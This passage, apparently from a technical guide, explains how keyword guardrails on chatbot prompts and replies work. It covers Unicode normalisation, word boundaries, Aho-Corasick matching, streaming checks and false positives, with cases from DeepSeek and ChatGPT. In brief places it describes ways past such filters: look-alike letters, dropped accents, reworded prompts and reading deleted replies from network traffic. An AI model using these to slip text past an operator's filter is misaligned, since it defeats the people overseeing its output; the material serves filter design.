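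#### Equivalent forms in Unicode

Unicode often has more than one way to store a character. The letter "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, a separate character that attaches to the letter before it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such sequences canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same abstract character and should always look the same on screen. Software converts them to one form in up to three steps:

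1. Split every composite character into its parts, repeating until nothing splits further.
2. Put any combining marks into a fixed order.
3. Recombine the parts into composite characters where possible.

Stopping after the second step gives Normalization Form D (NFD), and carrying out all three gives Form C (NFC). A filter can use either form if it does so consistently. The Unicode Consortium says programs should always treat canonically equivalent strings as equal. Doing so can't cause a false positive that a reader would notice, because the strings look the same. The conversion doesn't change ordinary unaccented English text.

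Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that mean much the same but may look different. The forms NFKD and NFKC turn wide letters, which Japanese and Chinese software often produces, into ordinary ones. They also replace the no-break space with an ordinary space and split the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i". Text copied from a typeset document may contain that character, and without this conversion a filter for "guaranteed profit" would miss "guaranteed proﬁt".

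These forms also destroy information, turning "10²" into "102", for example. The Consortium warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A filter can avoid the damage by normalising a copy for matching and sending the customer the original. Because normalisation can change a text's length, masking then requires the filter to track which characters in the original correspond to the match in the copy.

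A filter that receives a reply in pieces while the model is still generating it also has to normalise the text again around each join, because joining two normalised strings doesn't always give a normalised string. For example, if one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each piece is in Form C, but their combination should be the single character "â".

#### Capitals and accents

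W3C's *String Searching* (2026), a draft guide from the organisation that develops web standards, covers functions such as a browser's "find" command. It recommends ignoring case by default, using Unicode's full case folding. Most characters fold to one character, but a few fold to two, such as the German "ß", which becomes "ss". This lets "STRASSE" match "Straße", but it also makes a few different words match each other, such as "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass).

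Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless "i", and the capital of the dotless "ı" is "I". Software that lower-cases text by Turkish rules would turn "RISK-FREE" into "rısk-free" and miss the bank's phrase. W3C advises against applying such rules by default, though software may use them when it knows the language of the search term. Case folding also doesn't convert wide letters to ordinary ones, so the compatibility step is needed too.

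To remove accents, a filter can convert the text to NFD and then delete the combining marks. Some letters, such as the Danish "ø", don't split into a letter and a mark, so they need separate replacement rules. Google's `disregardDiacritics` switch makes the filter ignore accents. Ignoring accents can cause false matches, most clearly in languages where accents distinguish words. A Spanish profanity filter that lists "ano" (anus) and ignores accents would match every mention of "año" (year).

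W3C suggests a compromise for search functions in which "cote" finds "côte" but "côte" finds only "côte", because a person who types the accent probably wants it. This works poorly for a blocklist, because a user could get past an accented entry by leaving the accent off, as many people do anyway when typing quickly. A false match also does more harm in a filter that blocks the message than in a browser, where the person searching can skip it.

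#### Look-alike characters

The Cyrillic letter "і" looks like the Latin "i" but is a different character, and no normalisation form replaces one with the other. The Unicode Consortium has a separate standard, UTS #39, for detecting strings that look alike. It gives each character a prototype, one or more characters that represent its appearance. The prototype of "œ", for example, is "o" followed by "e". Software reduces each string to a skeleton:

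1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. A fuller version of this test first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which matters for Arabic and Hebrew. A phrase filter can look for the skeleton of a banned phrase inside the skeleton of the text.

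The test classes any two strings as either confusable or not. If *X* is confusable with *Y* and *Y* with *Z*, then *X* is confusable with *Z*, even if *X* and *Z* look little alike. The Consortium chose this over measuring how similar two characters look because measuring would need more computation and better data, and it accepts that the test may sometimes match too much. In its table, "m" has the prototype "rn" because the two are hard to tell apart in some typefaces, so a filter that banned "bum" would also match "burn".

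Removing invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. In a Persian example from UTS #39, a word means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner in the middle and "names of" without it.

The order of the steps affects the result. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo notes that a mathematical bold capital "𝐈" becomes an ordinary "I" under NFKC but a small "l" in the look-alike table. If the filter replaced look-alikes first, "𝐑𝐈𝐒𝐊" would turn into something like "rlsk". Applying NFKC and case folding first gives "risk".

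Look-alike replacement is of little use to the bank on its assistant's replies, because the assistant is unlikely to write "risk" with a Cyrillic letter unless a user asks it to. It is more useful on user input, where people may be trying to get a banned word past the filter.

#### White space and hyphens

Unicode has many kinds of white space, and W3C says that a search must treat them alike. NFKC converts some of them to ordinary spaces but leaves line breaks and double spaces unchanged. A filter can replace every run of white space with one ordinary space. This is among the safest steps, since readers hardly notice how many spaces separate two words.

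Hyphens are harder because English writers don't use them consistently. A customer would read "risk-free", "risk free" and "riskfree" as the same claim. If the filter replaces hyphens with spaces, it catches the first two but not the third. If it deletes both hyphens and spaces, it catches all three but also joins unrelated words. Even deleting only hyphens turns "re-sort" (sort again) into "resort".

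Replacing the hyphen with a space can also cause a false positive. "You can discuss the risk free of charge with an adviser" contains "risk free" as two whole words. Here "free" belongs with "of charge", but matching characters alone cannot detect that.

Normalisation should also come before any other step that replaces parts of the text. ByteChef runs its keyword check on the raw text, before other guardrails mask personal data. If a bank banned a competitor's name and that name appeared in an email address, a filter that ran after masking would miss it because a placeholder would have replaced the address.

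### Where word boundaries fail

Whole-word matching only works if software can tell where words begin and end. In English, spaces and punctuation mostly mark these boundaries. Microsoft's *Text boundaries* notes that Thai, Japanese and Chinese are written without spaces between words, and that Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables.

For example, a bank in China might ban 保本, which means "capital-guaranteed". The same two characters also appear together in 确保本行, but there they belong to separate words, 确保 ("ensure") and 本行 ("this bank"). Unicode's default rules put a boundary on both sides of every Chinese character, so a whole-word filter built on them would be no stricter here than substring matching and would flag this harmless phrase. ByteChef's rule matches a keyword only when no letter touches it, and Chinese characters count as letters. It would correctly ignore 确保本行,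 but it would also miss 本基金保本 ("this fund is capital-guaranteed") and nearly every other use of the banned phrase.

The usual remedy is a dictionary. The Unicode Consortium's *Break Rules*, a guide to its text-splitting software, describes adding dictionary lookup for languages such as Thai and Lao. A dictionary that contained 确保 and 本行 could split the harmless phrase correctly, but it would do less well with new product names and slang, which it might not contain.

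Korean uses spaces, but it attaches grammatical endings to words. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "I live in Chicago" has three segments between spaces but five words by Korean standards, because the ending that means "in" is attached directly to "Chicago". Unicode's default rules put no boundary between the Latin and Korean letters, so a whole-word filter for "Chicago" would miss it. Splitting wherever the script changes would fix this case, but separating the same ending from a name written in Korean letters would require a dictionary.

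German joins nouns into compounds, so a whole-word filter for "Garantie" (guarantee) would miss "Renditegarantie" (guarantee of returns). Case-insensitive substring matching would catch it, but it would also match "garantiert", which can mean "certainly" as well as "guaranteed".

Inflection, the change in a word's form with its grammatical role, breaks substring matching too. In Polish, "guaranteed profit" is "gwarantowany zysk" as the subject of a sentence but "gwarantowanego zysku" after "of". The first word's ending changes in the middle of the phrase, so the shorter form isn't a substring of the longer one. An operator could list every form of a few phrases, but a long list would reach the 10,000-entry limit set by AWS and Microsoft much sooner than in English.

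### Stems and misspellings

Stemming handles inflection by reducing each word to a common root before comparing. In W3C's example, "runs", "ran" and "running" all become "run". In the token formula, *a* is then a function that returns the stem. "Guaranteed returns" matches "guaranteed return" without a separate entry, and so does "guarantees a return" if the filter also skips short words such as "a".

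Stemming removes grammatical information that readers use. In "We guarantee returned cards will be shredded", it leaves the stems "guarantee" and "return" next to each other. A filter that matches this pair to catch promises of investment returns also flags this promise about old bank cards.

Edit distance deals with misspellings instead. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of string *u* and the first *j* characters of string *v*. If either part is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise it is the smallest of these numbers:

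- *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, for deleting a character
- *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, for inserting one
- *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the *i*th character of *u* equals the *j*th character of *v*, and 1 if it doesn't

A filter with a limit of *k* treats two words as the same if their distance is at most *k*. spaCy uses Levenshtein distance by default for its fuzzy matching. With a limit of 1, "garanteed" matches "guaranteed" because it is missing only one letter.

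A filter that allows one edit will match "disk" to "risk". One edit can turn "risk" into 230 other strings: 4 by deletion, 100 by substitution and 126 by insertion. Most of them aren't words, but "disk", "rise" and "brisk" are. Long words are safer. Few English words are one letter away from "guaranteed", for example. A sensible filter would therefore require short words to match exactly and allow one or two edits only in long ones. Even then, a filter that allows two edits would match "unguaranteed" to "guaranteed".

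### Eight strings, three match types

The table below applies three match types to the bank's two phrases, after case folding but no other normalisation. Whole-word matching follows Unicode's default boundaries. The regular expression allows any white space inside the first phrase, and either a hyphen or a white-space character inside the second:

```
guaranteed\s+return|risk[-\s]free
```

The vertical bar means "or". The expression has no word boundaries, so it matches everything that substring matching does.

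| Text | Makes a promise? | Whole word | Substring | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a guaranteed return of 6%. | Yes | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Guaranteed returns of 6% a year. | Yes | – | Fires | Fires |
| It has a \_guaranteed return\_ of 6%. | Yes | – | Fires | Fires |
| It has a guaranteed⏎return of 6%. | Yes | – | – | Fires |
| This fund is risk free. | Yes | – | – | Fires |
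| This is an unguaranteed return. | No | – | Fires | Fires |
| You can discuss the risk free of charge. | No | – | – | Fires |
| No investment is risk-free. | No | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The last text, the bank's false positive, triggers all three because it actually contains the phrase, so no stricter definition of "contains" will exclude it.

A regular expression can do better than any of these columns if the operator anticipates each variant. For example, `\bguaranteed\s+returns?\b` catches the plural and the line break and correctly ignores "unguaranteed return", although it misses the italics. spaCy's *Rule-based matching* recommends rules like this when there is a more or less finite number of examples to find, or a very clear pattern. The ways to promise a gain don't meet either condition, though the spellings of "guaranteed return" come close.

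Whole-word matching catches one of the five promises and wrongly flags one of the three harmless texts. Substring matching catches three promises and flags two harmless texts, and the regular expression catches all five and flags all three. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how often each string occurs in real replies, which eight hand-picked examples can't show. The bank's assistant will probably write "guaranteed returns" far more often than "unguaranteed return", so substring matching is worth using for that phrase. For a short word such as "risk", it would also flag "brisk" and "asterisk".

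## Searching prompts and replies for many phrases at once

The bank's blocklist has two phrases, but Bedrock and Foundry accept lists of 10,000. The obvious way to search for that many is to try each phrase at every position in the text. For a reply of 2,000 characters, that means at least 10,000 × 2,000 = 20 million comparisons, nearly all of which fail on the first letter or two. A modern processor might need a few hundredths of a second, which is tolerable for one reply but wasteful for a service that writes thousands a minute. The work also grows in proportion to the number of phrases.

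Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, described a way to search a text for every phrase in a single pass. They wrote it for a library search program at Bell Laboratories, which had been searching the titles of about 150,000 articles for one keyword at a time.

### Building the automaton

An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads characters. In the Aho-Corasick automaton, each state stands for text that could be the beginning of a listed phrase. The paper's example uses the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers".

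The program first builds a tree of prefixes. From an empty starting state, it adds the states "h" and "he" for the keyword "he", then adds "she" as a separate branch. "His" begins with "h", which already has a state, so the program adds only "hi" and "his". For "hers", it extends "he" with "her" and "hers". Because keywords that begin alike share states, the four keywords have 12 letters in total but need only nine states besides the start.

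The program then gives each state a failure link, which shows where to go when the next letter fits none of the state's branches. The link leads to the longest ending of the current text that is also the beginning of a keyword. If the machine has read "she" and the next letter is "r", no keyword begins with "sher", but "he" could still be the start of "hers". The failure link from "she" therefore leads to "he".

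The program finds the links for the shortest states first and works up to the longest. To find the link for "she", it looks up the link for "sh", which is "h", and checks whether "h" has a branch for "e". It does, so "she" links to "he". If there were no such branch, the program would follow the link from "h" and try again.

Each state also has an output set, the keywords that end there. When the program links "she" to "he", it copies the output of "he" into the output of "she", because any text that ends in "she" also ends in "he". The finished automaton looks like this:

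| State | Text read | Failure link | Output set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | – | – |
| 1 | h | 0 | – |
| 2 | he | 0 | he |
| 3 | s | 0 | – |
| 4 | sh | 1 (h) | – |
| 5 | she | 2 (he) | she, he |
| 6 | hi | 0 | – |
| 7 | his | 3 (s) | his |
| 8 | her | 0 | – |
| 9 | hers | 3 (s) | hers |

In state 0, any letter other than "h" or "s" leaves the machine where it is. The word "ushers" takes it through these moves:

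| Position | Letter | Moves | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 → 0 | – |
| 2 | s | 0 → 3 | – |
| 3 | h | 3 → 4 | – |
| 4 | e | 4 → 5 | she, he |
| 5 | r | 5 → 2 by failure link, then 2 → 8 | – |
| 6 | s | 8 → 9 | hers |

The machine finds "she" and "he" at the fourth letter and "hers" at the sixth. Although the three words overlap, it never goes back to an earlier letter.

### Why the length of the list hardly matters

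The machine makes exactly one forward move for each character, which lengthens the text that the state stands for by at most one character. Following a failure link shortens that text by at least one character. The machine can't remove more characters than it has added, so a text of *n* characters takes *n* forward moves and fewer than *n* failure moves, for a total below 2*n*. The text "ushers" took 7 moves out of a possible 11.

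That limit doesn't depend on the number of phrases, so a 2,000-character reply needs fewer than 4,000 moves whether the blocklist has two phrases or 10,000. Building the automaton takes time proportional to the total number of characters in the phrases, but the operator only has to rebuild it when the list changes. A longer list also takes more memory. A full Bedrock list, with 10,000 entries of 100 characters each, could need a million states.

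Aho and Corasick timed the old and new library programs on the same computer:

| Keywords | One at a time | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.79 hours | 0.18 hours |
| 24 | 1.27 hours | 0.21 hours |

With 60% more keywords, the old program took 61% longer and the new one 17% longer. The new program spent most of its time reading and unpacking the titles, not looking for keywords.

Reporting all the matches can still take a long time if there are many. If the list contains "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, and the text is a long run of the letter "a", almost every phrase ends at almost every position. A filter that blocks avoids this problem because it can stop at the first match.

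The automaton compares characters, so by itself it matches substrings. Matching whole words requires also checking the characters on either side of each match. The library program already offered this kind of check, so a librarian could let "ion" match "ions" but not "motion".

### Patterns that can stall a filter

The guarantee covers lists of fixed phrases. Foundry also accepts regular expressions, and the time these take depends on the engine, the software that does the matching.

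Many engines work by backtracking. They try one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if it fails, they return to the last point where they had a choice and try another. Suppose the bank wants to catch "guaranteed" followed by some words and a percentage, as in "guaranteed return of 6%", and writes this:

```
guaranteed (\w+\s?)+%
```

Here `\w+` matches one or more letters or digits, and `\s?` matches an optional space. The outer plus sign lets the whole group repeat. The assistant then writes a harmless reply: "Savings are guaranteed by the deposit insurance scheme up to the statutory limit. The rate is 2%."

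The pattern doesn't match, because the full stop after "limit" is neither a word character nor a space. But a backtracking engine may take a very long time to establish this. Since the space is optional, the engine can treat "by" as one group or as two, "b" and "y". The word "the" has two gaps between letters, so it can be divided in four ways. The ten words between "guaranteed" and the full stop contain 48 letters with 38 such gaps, so they can be divided in 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, ways. The engine has to try them all before it can report that there is no match. At 100 million attempts a second, that would take 46 minutes, and each extra letter in a word would double the time.

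An automaton-based engine avoids this by reading each character of the text once and tracking every position in the pattern that it could have reached. Reading "by" as one group or two leads to the same position, which the engine records only once. For a pattern of length *r* and a text of length *n*, the work is at most proportional to *r* × *n*, which here is 21 × 97, or about 2,000 steps.

The engine could also convert the pattern in advance into an automaton that is in only one state at a time, like the one for "ushers". It would then make one move per character, but as Aho and Corasick note, the number of states can grow to about 2*ʳ*. RE2, Google's regular-expression library, avoids this growth by building only the states that the text reaches. The tradeoff is that it leaves out some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

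The bank could also keep the backtracking engine and fix the pattern. The expression `guaranteed [\w\s]+%` matches almost the same texts, but it can match any given stretch in only one way, so the engine has far less to try.

#### Cloudflare's outage

On 2 July 2019, a single slow pattern took down a large part of the web. Cloudflare carries web traffic for many other companies and runs a firewall that checks it for attacks. According to the company's own account, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), an engineer released a new firewall rule at 13:42 UTC, and its regular expression used up nearly all the processing power on the machines that handled web traffic worldwide. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic, and visitors to its customers' sites saw an error page. Engineers turned off the whole firewall at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal at 14:09,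 27 minutes after the release.

The critical part of the pattern amounts to `.*.*=.*`, where `.*` matches any number of any characters. Both parts before the equals sign can match the same text, so a backtracking engine tries many ways of dividing it between them. The engine takes 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 to match "x=xx", 45 to match "x=xxx" and 555 when 20 x's follow the equals sign. With *k* x's, these four counts fit the formula *k*² + 7*k* + 15 exactly, so the growth is quadratic, which is much slower than in the bank's example. It still caused an outage because web requests can be long. If the formula holds, 10,000 characters after the equals sign would take about 100 million steps. Failing to match a string of 20 x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, far more than the successful match with 20 x's.

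Cloudflare had released the rule in "simulate" mode, its name for detect-only. A detect-only rule doesn't block requests it matches by mistake, but it still runs on every request and can slow them down.

The rule had also passed Cloudflare's tests, which checked that the firewall stopped attacks and let harmless requests through but didn't measure processing time. Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new attacks. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier. Staff then had trouble reaching the off switch because the login system for the control panel ran on the network that had failed.

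Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules and planned to move to RE2 or Rust's regular-expression engine, which both guarantee limits on running time. Graham-Cumming points out that Ken Thompson published the underlying method in 1968. Operators who write guardrail patterns can take similar precautions, and the most useful is probably to time each new pattern on long texts that almost match it, since an attacker could send such texts on purpose.

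### When a reply arrives in pieces

A filter receives a prompt all at once but usually receives a reply in pieces, because most chat services stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. A banned phrase may therefore begin in one piece and end in the next.

In Bedrock, a guardrail checks a streamed reply every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, but the operator can change the interval. In an AWS example with an interval of 3, the reply arrives as "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt". A filter that checked each piece separately would miss the word "Agent".

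The bank could have the same problem with 50-character pieces. Suppose its assistant writes "For most savers, the Income Fund offers a guaranteed return of 6% a year." The first piece ends in "guarante" and the next begins with "ed return". "Guaranteed return" has 17 characters, so a cut can split it in 16 places. If the phrase is equally likely to start at any position in a piece, a filter that checks each piece separately will miss 16 in every 50 occurrences, or 32%. For "risk-free", which has nine characters, it will miss 16%.

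With an Aho-Corasick automaton, the filter can search a reply that arrives in pieces without rereading earlier text. It only needs to store the number of the current state when a piece ends and continue from there when the next one arrives. This works because the state represents the longest ending of the text so far that could begin a listed phrase, and nothing earlier can affect a later match. If the filter instead searched the whole reply again each time, a 2,000-character reply arriving in 40 pieces of 50 characters each would require it to search 50 + 100 + … + 2,000 = 41,000 characters.

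#### Holding back unfinished matches

Keeping the state ensures that the filter finds a split phrase, but by then the customer may have seen the first half. To prevent that, the filter can hold back the text that the current state stands for and send everything before it. For example, the assistant might offer a "guaranteed review of fees", which isn't a promise of gains:

| New piece | Filter holds back | Customer receives |
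|---|---|---|
| "It offers a gua" | "gua" | "It offers a " |
| "ranteed re" | "guaranteed re" | Nothing yet |
| "view of fees." | Nothing | "guaranteed review of fees." |

If the third piece had been "turn of 6%.", the filter would have found "guaranteed return" and blocked the rest, so the customer would have received only "It offers a ".

For a phrase of *m* characters, the filter never has to hold back more than *m* − 1 characters, because one more would complete the match. The maximum is 16 characters for "guaranteed return" and 99 for a Bedrock entry of the maximum length, 100 characters. The filter holds back this much only when the reply so far ends in most of a banned phrase, and usually it holds back one letter or nothing.

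Whole-word matching needs one more character after the phrase. The character after "guaranteed return" could be a space, which ends the word, or an "s", which continues it, so the filter holds back all 17 characters until the next one arrives. It also has to store whether a word boundary came before the phrase, because it may already have sent the preceding character. Unicode's default boundary rules occasionally require a second character after the phrase, because an apostrophe counts as part of a word only if a letter follows it. The filter treats the end of the reply as a word boundary, then either blocks the held text or sends it.

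Some regular expressions can match text of any length. The pattern `guaranteed [\w\s]+%` allows any number of words before the percent sign, so the filter might have to hold back the rest of the sentence after "guaranteed". The bank could replace the plus sign with `{1,40}` to limit the gap to 40 characters, but the filter would then miss percentages further away.

Holding back unfinished matches hides only the banned phrase. If the phrase comes in the third paragraph, the customer has already read the two paragraphs leading up to it. An operator who wants customers to see either the whole reply or none of it has to wait until the model has finished before showing anything.

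### Checking before display or in parallel

Azure and Bedrock each give the operator two ways to check a streamed reply. By default, both collect part of the reply and check it before sending it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode. The text reaches the customer in larger chunks and with some delay.

In the asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk of text immediately and checks it in parallel. The text appears without delay, but the customer may see prohibited content before the check catches it. When the check finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the remaining chunks. It can't mask personal data in this mode, presumably because the customer has already received it.

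According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and then stops the stream. If the bank's assistant wrote 200 characters a second, a promise of a guaranteed return could stay on the screen for five seconds before Azure stopped the stream. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the check for copyrighted text flags about 990 characters that Azure has already sent.

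Stopping the stream doesn't remove text already on the screen, so Microsoft advises developers to have their application delete the flagged text when the signal arrives. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. Microsoft first offered the asynchronous filter only to customers approved to modify their content filters, but now any Azure customer can turn it on.

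Running a phrase filter in parallel saves little time, because the automaton is fast and rarely holds back more than a few characters. Most of the delay comes from slower checks based on meaning. Ideally, the bank would run its blocklist before display and any slower checks in parallel. But both platforms apply one mode to the whole guardrail, so the bank would probably have to run the phrase filter in its own application.

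#### DeepSeek's deleted replies

In January 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek showed users some answers and then removed them, because it checked the text after displaying it. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reports that the app and website began to type out an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, got English answers of several hundred words on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, which vanished about two seconds after they appeared, and advises readers to save their answers quickly.

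In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They put together 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each version to every service five times, for a total of 6,000 tests. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and the service, so they could see text that didn't stay on the screen. Some blocked replies had reached the user's computer almost complete, so anyone who recorded the traffic could read them even if the page deleted them immediately.

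The researchers found that blocking was extremely consistent for questions but much less so for replies. This is what one would expect if the model words its reply differently each time, because the output filter may then receive a forbidden passage in one test and not in the next, while the input filter always receives the same question.

The deletions show that something checked the replies after the model wrote them, but not whether it searched for phrases. Li sometimes got an answer by replacing "Xi Jinping" with "China" in a question. A phrase filter would produce that result, but so could a classifier or the model's own training. Meyer found that a small version of DeepSeek's model answered questions about Tiananmen when it ran on a laptop, outside the company's service. That fits with a check outside the model, but it is weak evidence because the small version was a different model,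 built on Qwen or Llama.

### What the application receives from Azure

An application that uses a hosted model has to recognise when the filter has stepped in. Azure returns an HTTP status code, the number that web services use to report the outcome of a request, and each reply also has a field called `finish_reason`. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists these combinations:

| Event | Status | `finish_reason` | What the application gets |
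|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | 400 | – | An error and no reply |
| Filter blocks a streamed reply | 200 | `content_filter` | The pieces sent before the block |
| Filter blocks an unstreamed reply | 200 | `content_filter` | Usually nothing, in rare cases part of the reply |
| Reply passes | 200 | `stop` or `length` | The reply |
| Filter fails to run | 200 | `stop` or `length` | The unchecked reply, with an error note |

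Status 400 means that the service rejected the request, and 200 means that it succeeded. A blocked reply returns 200 because Azure accepted the prompt and the model generated text. If the bank's application checked only the status code, it would treat a reply that the filter had cut off mid-sentence as a finished answer. It also has to read `finish_reason`, which arrives with the last piece of a streamed reply.

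As on Bedrock, a blocked reply costs the operator more than a blocked prompt, because Azure also charges for the text the model generated before the filter stopped it.

As the last row of the table shows, Azure's filter lets text through unfiltered when it is down or can't finish in time. The only sign is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to look for. The bank's application must therefore withhold the reply until it has read the filter results, so it can't show each piece of the reply as soon as it arrives.

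## Harmless text that contains a banned phrase

The bank's filter fires on "No investment is risk-free" whichever match type it uses. Phrase filters fire on harmless text for at least six reasons, and only the first one in the table below is a matching problem. The last column assumes that the operator can exempt longer phrases, so that the filter ignores a banned entry inside one of them. Google's exemptions can't do this because they only remove whole entries.

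| Cause | Banned entry | Harmless text | Whole-word matching | Exempting longer phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry inside a longer word | sex | Our Sussex branch opens at nine. | Fixes it | Fixes it, one word at a time |
| Second sense | gender | We recorded each fish's weight and gender. | No help | Helps only in set phrases |
| Name | gay | Tyson Gay ran in the first heat. | No help | Helps one name at a time |
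| Quotation or warning | guaranteed return | Is "guaranteed return" a sign of fraud? | No help | Helps only with set wordings |
| Negation | risk-free | No investment is risk-free. | No help | Helps only with set wordings |
| Use within the group | queer | As a queer man, I loved this film. | No help | No help |

### Scunthorpe and other longer words

In 1996, Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL and gave his home town as Scunthorpe, in the north of England. AOL's registration program rejected it because the second to fifth letters spell an obscene word. Blackie could register by spelling the town "Sconthorpe", according to RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about the hazards of computers. An AOL spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" and that technicians were working to remove the block (Smith,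 *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, 2016). People still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

In 2004, Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter against sexual search results, was hiding the website of the Sussex Archaeological Society. Matt Cutts of Google defended the filter, saying that people who turn it on mostly don't mind if it is overcautious. That is a fair point about the people searching, but the archaeologists had not chosen the filter and still lost visitors.

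Neither case involved a language model, and whole-word matching would have prevented both. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* calls searching for substrings much more dangerous than searching for whole words. Whole-word matching works less well on text without spaces, such as hashtags. In May 2020, Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a newspaper report that misspellings such as #cummnings and #dominiccummigs trended instead. Both contain "cum" but not "cumming", so the banned entry was probably the longer word. Whole-word matching would have let #dominiccummings through, but also any obscene hashtag that runs its words together.

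### Words with a second sense

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, measured how often tweets containing listed terms were hate speech. Their list came from Hatebase, a collection of terms that internet users had identified as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, gathered 85.4 million of their tweets, and took a random sample of about 25,000 that contained one. At least three paid workers labelled each tweet. Their instructions said that a word, however offensive, didn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech. For 24,802 of the tweets, a majority agreed on a label:

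| Label | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive but not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

The list's precision on these tweets is 5% under a policy that prohibits only hate speech and about 81% under one that prohibits all offensive language. An operator who borrows a blocklist therefore needs to check which policy its creators meant it to enforce.

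The study can't measure recall because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term. It is also nearly ten years old and covers tweets rather than conversations with a language model, so its percentages are a poor guide to what a chatbot's filter would catch today.

The tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive included ones with "charlie" and "bird", which Hatebase lists but people rarely use hatefully. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that Hatebase also lists "India" as a slur, although nearly everyone who writes the word means the country. The paper warns that a program that automatically extends such a list with similar words would add the names of other countries.

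Exempting longer phrases can't solve this, since nobody could list all the harmless phrases that contain "bird". The operator can delete the entry, but the filter will then miss its hateful uses. If someone must use a word list, Davidson and colleagues recommend a small one with higher precision over a large one with higher recall. Deleting "India" would reduce recall very little.

### Names

In March 2025, the Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images that the US military had marked for removal under a Pentagon order to take down material promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, report that the list included pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of service members surnamed Gay. It also included photos of a dredging project, apparently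 because an engineer in them had that surname, and a photo of biologists recording the gender of fish.

The reporters inferred from these examples that a keyword search was responsible, and they don't mention a language model. This is plausible for these pictures, but it doesn't explain everything on the list. For example, it is unclear why the list includes a Marine Corps photo titled "Deadlift contenders raise the bar pound by pound".

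An exemption for "Enola Gay" would fix that one name, but people's names are harder to exempt. In 2008, the news site OneNewsNow automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in a report about the sprinter Tyson Gay. According to Smith, the published version said that "Homosexual" had slowed down too early in his heat. An exemption for "Tyson Gay" wouldn't have prevented this error, because sports reporters usually give only the surname after the first mention. Ignoring the word when it is capitalized would have worked here, but it would also let the word through in many headlines and at the start of any sentence.

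#### ChatGPT's blocked names

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". This case did involve a language model. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, holds an account of what users saw: a reply broke off partway, its text disappeared, and an error message took its place. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt was enough to end the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect:

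- Brian Hood
- Jonathan Turley
- Jonathan Zittrain
- David Faber
- Guido Scorza

Ars Technica attributed the failures to a fixed filter on ChatGPT's output. The names did not cause failures in OpenAI's API, which lets developers use its models in their own software, or on its testing site for developers. This suggests that the block was in the ChatGPT application, not in the model's training.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer" and kept it out of replies. By Tuesday 3 December, ChatGPT could say the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names, which OpenAI's explanation does not cover, still produced an error.

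One of the other blocks probably resulted from a dispute with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. He threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct as a whistleblower. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI resolved the dispute by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and the other names are probably on the list because of similar complaints.

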